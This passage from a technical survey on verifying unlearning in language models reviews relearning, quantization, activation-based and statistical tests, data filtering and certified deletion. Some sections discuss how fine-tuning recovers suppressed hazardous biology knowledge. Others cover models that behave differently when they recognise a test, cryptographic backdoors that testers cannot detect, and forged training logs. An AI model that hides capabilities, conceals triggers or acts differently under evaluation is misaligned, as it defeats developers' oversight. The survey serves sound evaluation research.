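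The results were different for the invented birthdays. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so a rate below 35% is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, whose invented authors are also taught to the model through fine-tuning. A method that removes TOFU's facts from a model may only hide facts learned in pretraining.

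The researchers ran two further experiments to check the test itself. In one, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out fifth of the birthdays was 31.2%, but this was the best result from several training settings, so luck could explain much of the gap above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on the other birthdays therefore taught the model little or nothing about the held-out ones.

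The other experiment checked whether the test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The facts had to remain in the first half, but accuracy on them fell to 35%. Retraining raised it to 83%, about the same as the model's accuracy on birthdays it was supposed to keep (82%).

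A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they were only suppressed. If each fact were suppressed by a separate mechanism, retraining on some facts would not restore the others, and the test would miss the suppressed facts. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts.

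### Newer methods under the same kind of test

Later methods score better on output tests, but many still lose much of their effect after retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B by the same limited amount and measured how much accuracy they regained on WMDP.

| Methods | Effect of unlearning | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
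|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Almost none | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | Lower accuracy on hazardous topics, ordinary text mostly unaffected | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | Severe damage to the whole model | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Unlearning reduced the model's original accuracy by 48.4% with RMU and by 53.9% with Adaptive RMU. The RMU model then regained 27.4 percentage points, and the Adaptive RMU model regained 30.2. If the badly damaged models were guessing at 25%, those reductions equal about 27 and 30 points, so both models recovered nearly all the accuracy they had lost.

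The other rows show why a small gain is hard to interpret. Retraining recovered no accuracy after ATU, RSV and Obliviate because these methods hadn't removed any. It recovered almost none after the methods in the last row because the models had largely stopped working, with perplexity on ordinary text up by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A relearning test should therefore report the model's general ability and its accuracy before retraining, as well as the gain.

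Other recent papers test unlearned models by retraining them on the forget set itself. The method proposed in *BLADE* (2026) had by far the lowest leakage of eight methods in one TOFU test, but its performance suffered after a single pass over the forgotten data, as did that of PDU, the constrained-optimisation method. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with its method regained the forgotten answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" replies, but were less resistant than a model retrained without the forget set. The comparison with a retrained model is essential because training on the forget set would teach the answers to any model.

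*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models recover the forgotten knowledge after any unlearning method if retraining goes on long enough, so the speed of recovery matters and the final accuracy means little. The measured speed depends heavily on the training algorithm and data. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm, no model recovered anything, including the retrained reference, so an evaluator who used only that algorithm would have concluded that every method was robust. With Adafactor, another algorithm, all the models lost so much general ability that the test was useless. Retraining on a mix of forgotten and retained examples recovered the most knowledge, far more than retraining on indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples.

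### When the test teaches the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some tests teach the model the information they are meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Microsoft released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model's original training can't have included the answers. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly.

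The questions must therefore contain patterns that help a model choose the right option without knowing the fact. If an unlearned model improved by the same amount, that would not be evidence that it had retained the facts. WMDP has a similar weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Retraining on some WMDP questions could teach a model this trick, and removing overlapping questions, as Deeb and Roger did, would not necessarily prevent it. This objection applies less to their results on historical years and birthdays.

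The best control is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge:

evidence of hidden knowledge = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the never-exposed model

Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model from 30% to 60% and a never-exposed model from 30% to 45%. The retraining itself could then account for 15 points of the unlearned model's gain, and only the other 15 suggest hidden knowledge. This subtraction is crude because it assumes both models learn equally well from the new examples, but it is much better than counting the whole gain as hidden knowledge.

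A control model that was never trained on the facts is easy to build when the facts are invented. Deeb and Roger had one for their invented birthdays but not for the facts learned in pretraining, since that would have required pretraining another model without them. O'Brien and colleagues have since released pairs of models trained with and without text on hazardous biology, and the models trained without it could serve as controls for WMDP.

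Even without that control, some recoveries are too large to be explained by the model learning new material. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and others in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can't teach that much biology, and picking the longest option would score only 46%.

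Feng and colleagues also found that measured recovery can depend on the answer format. When they scored a model by which letter, A to D, it assigned the highest probability, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy on WMDP. When they scored it by the probability of each answer's text, the recovery was much weaker, particularly after NPO. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when their format matched that of the unlearning data. A test in one format can therefore overstate or understate how much knowledge a model retains, and Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results across several formats.

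Their argument about prompts is less convincing. Some evaluations place an automatically optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers in an earlier experiment amounted to about 1,430 bits, so the string might contain the answers. This shows only that the answers could fit. The earlier experiment optimised its string on fewer than ten questions, which can't have supplied the answers to more than a thousand others.

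They also ran their own experiment, optimising a string on a model that had memorised the whole test. Placing the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string could have passed on information about the answers, but it may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

They propose that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model. This is sensible, though they acknowledge that their ways of measuring it are rough.

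### Harmless changes

Some changes to a model add no information about the forgotten material. The simplest is quantization, which companies and hobbyists routinely use to reduce a model's memory needs by storing each weight with fewer digits.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. In its opening example, the model's retention of the forgotten knowledge returned to about 89%. The paper attributes this to unlearning changing the weights very little, so that rounding often gives the original and unlearned models the same values. Since the rounded original retains most of the material, the rounded unlearned model does too.

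Coarser rounding erases more of the unlearning because more weights round to the same value they would have had without it. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318 and the allowed values are 0.1 apart. Both versions round to 0.3. With four-bit rounding, which allows 16 values, a weight that moves by 1% of the spacing has about a 1% chance of rounding to a different value. Eight bits allow 256 values, so over the same range the spacing is 17 times finer and the same move has about a 17% chance. Coarser rounding also adds more error to everything else the model does.

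A positive result from this test is hard to dispute, because rounding can't supply a fact that the training data never contained. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because if unlearning moved the weights by more than the spacing, the change would survive rounding whether it had removed the knowledge or only blocked it.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also recover suppressed capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, to a model that knew hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly failed. Models that had never seen the hazardous text did not improve on the biology questions after the same fine-tuning, so the first model had not learned the answers from Wikipedia.

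### Reading the activations

An evaluator can also look for traces of the forgotten data without changing the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared the activations of models before and after unlearning on TOFU. Their target is a label Y, which is 1 if a question belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. With B for the original model's activations and U for the unlearned model's, they split the information about the label as follows:

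I(Y; B) = information only in B + information shared by B and U

The information found only in B is what unlearning removed, and they call the shared part residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from each model's activations, and require the two predictions to agree.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. The last column converts the shared information into the accuracy of a classifier with the same error rate on forget questions as on other questions, assuming equal numbers of each.

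| Model | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 86% |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 82% |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 79% |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 72% |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Retrained reference | Not reported | 0.002 | 53% |

The retrained model is an important control because its near-zero score suggests that the classifier didn't recognise forget questions from their wording alone. All five unlearned models kept more information than the reference, and their order was the same for a Gemma and a Qwen model. Residual knowledge also correlated with how well two known recovery methods worked. For recovery by fine-tuning, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

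The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. Every row uses the same original model, so by Goel and colleagues' equation the removed and residual parts should always add up to the same total. They add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU, so the estimates must be off by a fair amount.

The label is also a limited proxy for knowledge. A model may recognise that a question concerns a removed author without knowing the answer, and a model trained to refuse such questions must recognise them to do so. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only membership in the forget set.

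A low score does not prove removal either. RMU left the least residual information of the five unlearning methods, yet tests by Deeb and Roger and by Ataee and Triantafillou largely reversed its effect. RMU scrambles activations, so a test based on activations is likely to find little, even if the facts are still stored in the weights. Goel and colleagues' estimator gives a lower bound on the shared information, so a low score is inconclusive, although a high score is still meaningful.

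Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, checked whether traces in the activations predict what retraining brings back. They examined 398 public models that eight methods had trained to forget part of TOFU. For each question that hints at an author without naming them, they translated activations from the middle and later layers into the words those activations would make more likely. If part of the author's name ranked among the top ten, they counted the author as accessible. They used only questions where the model's reply did not mention the name, and calculated

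score = (unlearned rate − retrained rate) / (original rate − retrained rate)

A score of 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had a higher rate of access than the retrained reference. The median for training on "I don't know" replies was 1.00, so this method hardly changed the traces, while the median for NPO was 0.

Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, as Deeb and Roger had done with facts. They gave the retrained reference the same training and subtracted its gains. Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and to recover more answers (0.35). But among models that had passed a basic forgetting test, the correlation with recovered answers was only 0.18. The score did no better than chance at predicting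 which individual facts would return. That would make sense if the method had blocked a shared route to many facts, like the gate in the toy calculation.

Robustness varied widely between settings of the same method. Among models trained with gradient difference, 2.5% of the tested answers were recovered in one group and 80% in another. The robust group also had better general ability, so model collapse can't explain the difference. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast for RMU (0% and 69.5%) but didn't report general ability for those models. The models learned TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so the low recovery rate for gradient difference fits what Deeb and Roger found with birthdays and may not extend to pretrained knowledge.

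In their last experiment, they trained models to lower the score directly. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The traces were still there, but this particular test had become worse at detecting them. It is therefore safer for developers to keep at least one test out of training and use it only for evaluation.

### Leaving nothing to recover

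If a model never learns something, it has no suppressed capability to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data before pretraining. The first stage needed little compute. It checked every document for listed terms, and about 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained at least two. The stricter version removed all of these documents, while the more selective version used a small language model during the final stage of training to identify the harmless ones and restore them.

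O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on hazardous biology, with no visible loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The researchers report that fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

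Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computation used in training and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. These figures cover only adding a filter to a training run that would happen anyway. A developer with a finished model would have to repeat the whole run.

Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, and they did well on questions when given a research abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology questions. These experiments don't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing knowledge from the rest of its training.

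Lee and colleagues start with an already trained model, apply ordinary unlearning, and then train a new model with random weights to copy the unlearned model's output probabilities. This copying, called distillation, transfers the behavior that shows in the unlearned model's outputs without the suppressed capabilities that remain in its weights. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the new models relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

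Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. Larger values of α made the model more robust but required more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it. Two earlier methods designed to resist retraining, SAM and RepNoise, deteriorated significantly under longer retraining.

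These savings come from very small models and abilities that are easy to separate. The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to WMDP with Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A large developer could distill on more text, but nobody has shown that this would close the gap.

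How well distillation works also depends on the quality of the unlearning before it. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the removed operations and 62% on the ones to keep. A method that maximises entropy left it with 1.3% and 80%, and the model distilled from that version was more robust. The new model learns from the old one's probabilities, so if the old model still gives a secret in 1% of its replies, a faithful copy will too. A developer who plans to distil a model therefore needs to lower its leakage probability first.

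## What verification can and cannot establish

The claim that a model has lost a capability covers every prompt and every possible reply, so one confirmed leak refutes it, but no number of clean replies can prove it. A correct answer is weaker evidence of a leak when the fact is easy to guess, because it shows that the model can produce the fact but not that it learned the fact from the forget set.

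A batch of clean replies supports a narrower statement:

P(the judge flags a sampled reply) ≤ u, with confidence 1 − α, for the prompt, decoding settings and weights tested

For 1,024 clean replies and 95% confidence, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound u is 0.29%. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5% risk between an upper and a lower bound and gives 0.36% for the same replies. Evaluators should therefore state which version they used. They should also choose the number of samples in advance, because the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence if they keep sampling until it looks good.

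### The prompt, the settings and the weights

To cover more than one prompt, an evaluator can draw prompts at random from real traffic and sample one reply to each. If none of 1,000 replies leaks, then at most 0.3% of replies to such traffic leak, again with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence that the model will withstand a user who tries different wordings until one works, because a wording that makes up a millionth of the traffic hardly affects the overall leak rate. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which paraphrases and multilingual questions often recovered content that a model seemed to have unlearned.

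Decoding settings can change a test's result even when the prompt stays the same. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to one prompt at two temperatures, and found no harmful replies at 0.7 but four at 1.0. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use only the settings it tested, but anyone who has the weights can choose others.

A bound also applies to only one set of weights. A quantized copy, a fine-tuned version or a later update is a different model with its own leakage probability. Relearning tests cover some altered versions, but only those produced by the retraining that the evaluator tried.

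### A judge that misses leaks

Suppose the judge catches a share s of all leaks and never raises a false alarm. If the true leakage probability is p, the judge flags a reply with probability s × p. The Clopper–Pearson bound limits this product, so

p ≤ u / s

A judge that misses half of all leaks has s = 0.5, which doubles the bound for 1,024 clean replies from 0.29% to 0.58%. The evaluator would need about 2,050 clean replies to bring the bound back to 0.29%. The last column of the table shows what each bound allows if someone asks the question 128 more times.

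| Leaks the judge catches | 95% upper bound on p | Highest chance of a leak in 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29% | 31% |
| 90% | 0.32% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.58% | 53% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 98% |

In practice s is also an estimate. If the judge catches 50 of 100 known leaks, s could be as low as about 41% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound on p to about 0.7%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they give only 90% confidence.

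The formula assumes that the judge misses this model's leaks at the same rate as the known ones. Suppose a keyword judge catches every leak that copies the original wording but no paraphrases, and half of the known leaks are paraphrases. Its measured s is 0.5. If the model leaks only in paraphrases, s is actually zero, and the judge would find no leaks in any number of samples even if the model leaked every time. Developers run this risk when they train a model against the same judge they later use to test it.

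False alarms loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. They matter more for refutation, because they can make a clean model seem to leak. Someone should therefore check a flagged reply before treating it as a counterexample.

Research on judges has not identified a single best one. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language model that judges whether each answer is correct. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, this changed the ranking of unlearning methods and the gaps between them. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues also consider such judges often more accurate than older metrics, whose failures few researchers have studied.

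*Open-MMUnlearning* compared 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text, and measures of word overlap did well. Metrics based on fill-in-the-blank and classification questions gave stable results when the models changed, but they were poor at distinguishing models that had seen the target knowledge from models that had not. Stability alone doesn't show that a metric is good, since a metric that gave every model the same score would also be stable.

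### From the test to deployment

A bound carries over to deployment only if the model behaves alike in both. Let d be the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any set of replies. Then

leakage in deployment ≤ leakage in the test + d

A difference d of one percentage point would raise a bound from 0.29% to 1.29%, and test replies alone can't show that d is small. Monitoring a model after release could reveal a difference, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests indicating that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

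A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes noticing a test from behaving differently because of it. Only a difference in behaviour affects the bound. The post criticises Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of that difference. Judging a random sample of real conversations would give more direct evidence, where privacy rules allow it.

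### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights. A regulator may therefore be unable to confirm a deletion by inspecting the model's weights.

Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each step moves the weights by the average of the changes that the individual examples would cause. Different batches can have the same average. A batch whose two examples would move a weight by 2 and 8 moves it by 5, and so does a batch whose examples would move it by 4 and 6. A model's owner could train on the first batch and record the second in the training log. Someone reading the log could then conclude that the model was never trained on the example that would move the weight by 8, although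 the false record leaves the weights unchanged.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In their scenario, the owner gives a verifier a log of batches and saved weights, and the verifier repeats each step to check whether it produces the next saved weights. The verifier has to tolerate small errors because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The owner has the complete original log and needs to replace only the batches that contained the deleted record.

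They prove that a second dataset, drawn independently from the same source, can forge a log of m steps to within 2ε per step with probability at least

[(1 − v)(1 − vⁿ)]^m, where v = σ²/(bε²)

Here b is the batch size, n is the number of batches in the second dataset, and σ measures how much the changes vary between examples. As b grows, v approaches zero and forging becomes almost certain. But the guarantee is weak for ordinary batch sizes. For a log of 1,000 steps, a 90% probability of forging requires v to be about 0.0001. If σ is ten times ε, each batch must then contain about a million examples.

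A direct search works with much smaller batches. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and looked for replacement batches of 1,000 images that left out a chosen one. The resulting weights differed from the originals by only about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the search to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They describe these results as initial and accept that some verification schemes might detect the forgeries.

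They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. This is a serious objection to any definition that accepts a model because its weights are close to weights that training without the data could produce, since the original model may meet that definition before any unlearning. Approximate unlearning in the (ε, δ) sense instead compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. This definition still makes sense if it specifies how training samples its batches, but nobody can check it from a single set of weights.

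Even a method with a mathematical guarantee needs evidence that the developer ran it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer proves to an outsider that a program ran as specified.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable. It replaces the unknown model with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test. It proves that this condition, combined with a limit on lost utility, implies approximate unlearning. An auditor would still have to test the condition on a finite sample.

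### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so that anyone with a secret key can make a tiny change to an application and get it approved.

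One of their constructions alters a model so that it behaves differently from the original only when its input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can submit inputs but lacks the key can't find even one input on which the two models differ.

A sampling bound for such a model could be correct even if the model is dangerous. If the trigger were a specific 128-bit code, 10¹⁵ random guesses would have about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of including it, but someone who knew the code would trigger the model every time.

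Another of their results holds even if the tester sees all the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in lattices.

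These theorems concern classifiers and a malicious trainer. Under the stated assumptions, they rule out an efficient test that could take any model and certify that it contains no hidden backdoor. They don't show that language models contain such backdoors, or that an honest developer's failed unlearning would be hard to detect. Relearning and quantization have exposed many unlearning failures. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably be detectable.

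The usual defenses against backdoors also have limits. The signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are. Verifiable computation would have to cover the random numbers as well as the training steps, because tampering with the random numbers alone can plant some of these backdoors.

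### When training happens in stages

Even an honest developer may not be able to say what a method will do to a model with an unknown training history. The theorem by Yu and colleagues about two copies of a linear model, trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, assumes more parameters than examples and a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the copies' weights, the difference after t steps of gradient ascent on the forget set is

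Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and X contains the inputs of the k forget examples. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies in the directions of those inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part grows by 10% per step, it increases from 0.01 to about 1.2 after 50 steps.

One experiment used gradient ascent to try to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model forget its refusals. This lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 2.7 when the refusal data had come in the third of four training stages. When that data had come in the last stage, gradient ascent raised the log-probability by 0.86, making the refusals more likely.

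Equivalence to retraining is still well defined if the definition specifies the order of the remaining stages. But a successful test on one model does not validate the method for a model with a different training history. The theorem also does not cover methods that prepare for deletion during training or whose certificates rely on stronger assumptions.

### Exact and certified deletion

Preparing for deletion makes an exact guarantee possible. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

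1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, return to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that shard's model without it.

If the developer follows the procedure, the final system has the same distribution as one that never used the example, so the guarantee doesn't depend on sampling replies.

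With 20 shards, one deletion affects a twentieth of the data, but sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. If K requests fall on shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − (19/20)^K, which is 34% for 8 requests and 86% for 39. Bourtoule and colleagues found that retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch for 8 requests on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

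Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the purchase data and by 19.45 points on ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy on complex tasks to about two points, but the deletion guarantee then covers only the later training.

The ImageNet result suggests why sharding has not carried over to large language models. Each shard's model learns from only part of the data, which hurts performance more on harder tasks. The models' outputs are also harder to combine, because a majority vote works for labels but not for text, where two models rarely write the same paragraph. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had this problem with models that generate synthetic data, and pooled samples from all of them instead of voting.

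For a chatbot, pooling would mean letting a randomly chosen model answer, and with 20 shards that model would have been trained on only a twentieth of the data. Averaging the models' token probabilities would use all 20, but the service would have to run every model for each token. Removing a fact that appeared in every shard would also require retraining all 20 models.

Certified deletion updates the existing model and proves how close the result is to a retrained model. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as an update together with such a proof, and argues that experimental results alone are not enough where privacy is at stake.

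For some simple models, a certificate can come from the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss on the retained data is shaped like a bowl, with retraining ending at its lowest point. If it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, then

distance to the retrained weights ≤ size of the gradient / λ

A gradient of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1 would put the updated weights within 0.001 of the retrained ones. Random noise can then hide the remaining difference, provided that the retrained reference gets the same kind of noise. A standard formula from differential privacy sets the amount:

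standard deviation of noise = distance × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, each weight needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

Logistic regression with a suitable penalty has a loss of this shape, but a language model's loss has many low points, so a small gradient doesn't show how far the model is from the one that retraining would produce. The noise would also be a problem, because across eight billion weights, noise of 0.01 per weight adds up to a distance of about 900, nearly a million times the difference it has to hide.

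Yu and colleagues add that certified methods typically need more than the forget set, such as access to the retained data or control over the original training. For models trained on trillions of tokens, they consider revisiting even a small fraction of the retained data prohibitive. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* extends certificates to deep networks, but it defines its guarantee relative to a special certifying algorithm, which may differ from ordinary retraining.

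### The dispute over fixed reference answers

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that evaluators of large language models fall back on proxy metrics when they have no certificates or retrained references. Researchers using small datasets such as TOFU can build a retrained reference, but they disagree about how to compare an unlearned model with it. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho and colleagues accept the retrained model as the standard but object to comparing the two models only on a fixed set of answers, as TOFU's forget quality does.

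Forget quality is reported as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so zero is the best score. After gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the examples shown, the model still repeated the original answers word for word. Those scores used paraphrases of the answers. When tested on the original answers, the unlearned model scored −31.05.

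This is a good reason not to treat a rising score as partial forgetting. It is a weaker objection to the test itself, because a score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which still indicates a clear difference from the retrained model.

Their alternative, FADE, compares the models on replies that the models themselves generate:

FADE = KL(retrained ‖ unlearned) + KL(unlearned ‖ retrained)

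The estimate uses 100 sampled answers per question, and the baseline comes from models retrained with three random seeds. No unlearning method came close to the baseline on TOFU. DPO and NPO often levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as training continued.

The next table converts some of their measurements into probabilities. The question is about the profession of an invented author's father, which none of the retrained models had seen.

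| Answer | Retrained model A | Retrained model B | Retrained model C | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% | 1 in 80 billion |
| A dietitian | 3% | 0.07% | 0.002% | 1 in 180 billion |

The NPO model almost never makes the guesses an uninformed model would make. But the retrained models also differ from each other, and model A is about 180 times as likely as model C to answer "videographer". The answers compared come from model A's ten most likely replies, which exaggerates the differences. Even so, someone who uses only one retrained model for comparison could mistake an accident of the retrained model's training for a property of forgetting.

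*TILDE* (2026) applies FADE beyond language models, to test whether image generators have forgotten a concept. FADE suits developers who want an unlearned model to behave like one retrained without the data, but not those who want it to refuse. A retrained model would usually guess, so a model that consistently refuses scores badly.

FADE also compares only outputs, so a score of zero would not prove removal, as the relearning test on Lee and colleagues' bilingual model showed.
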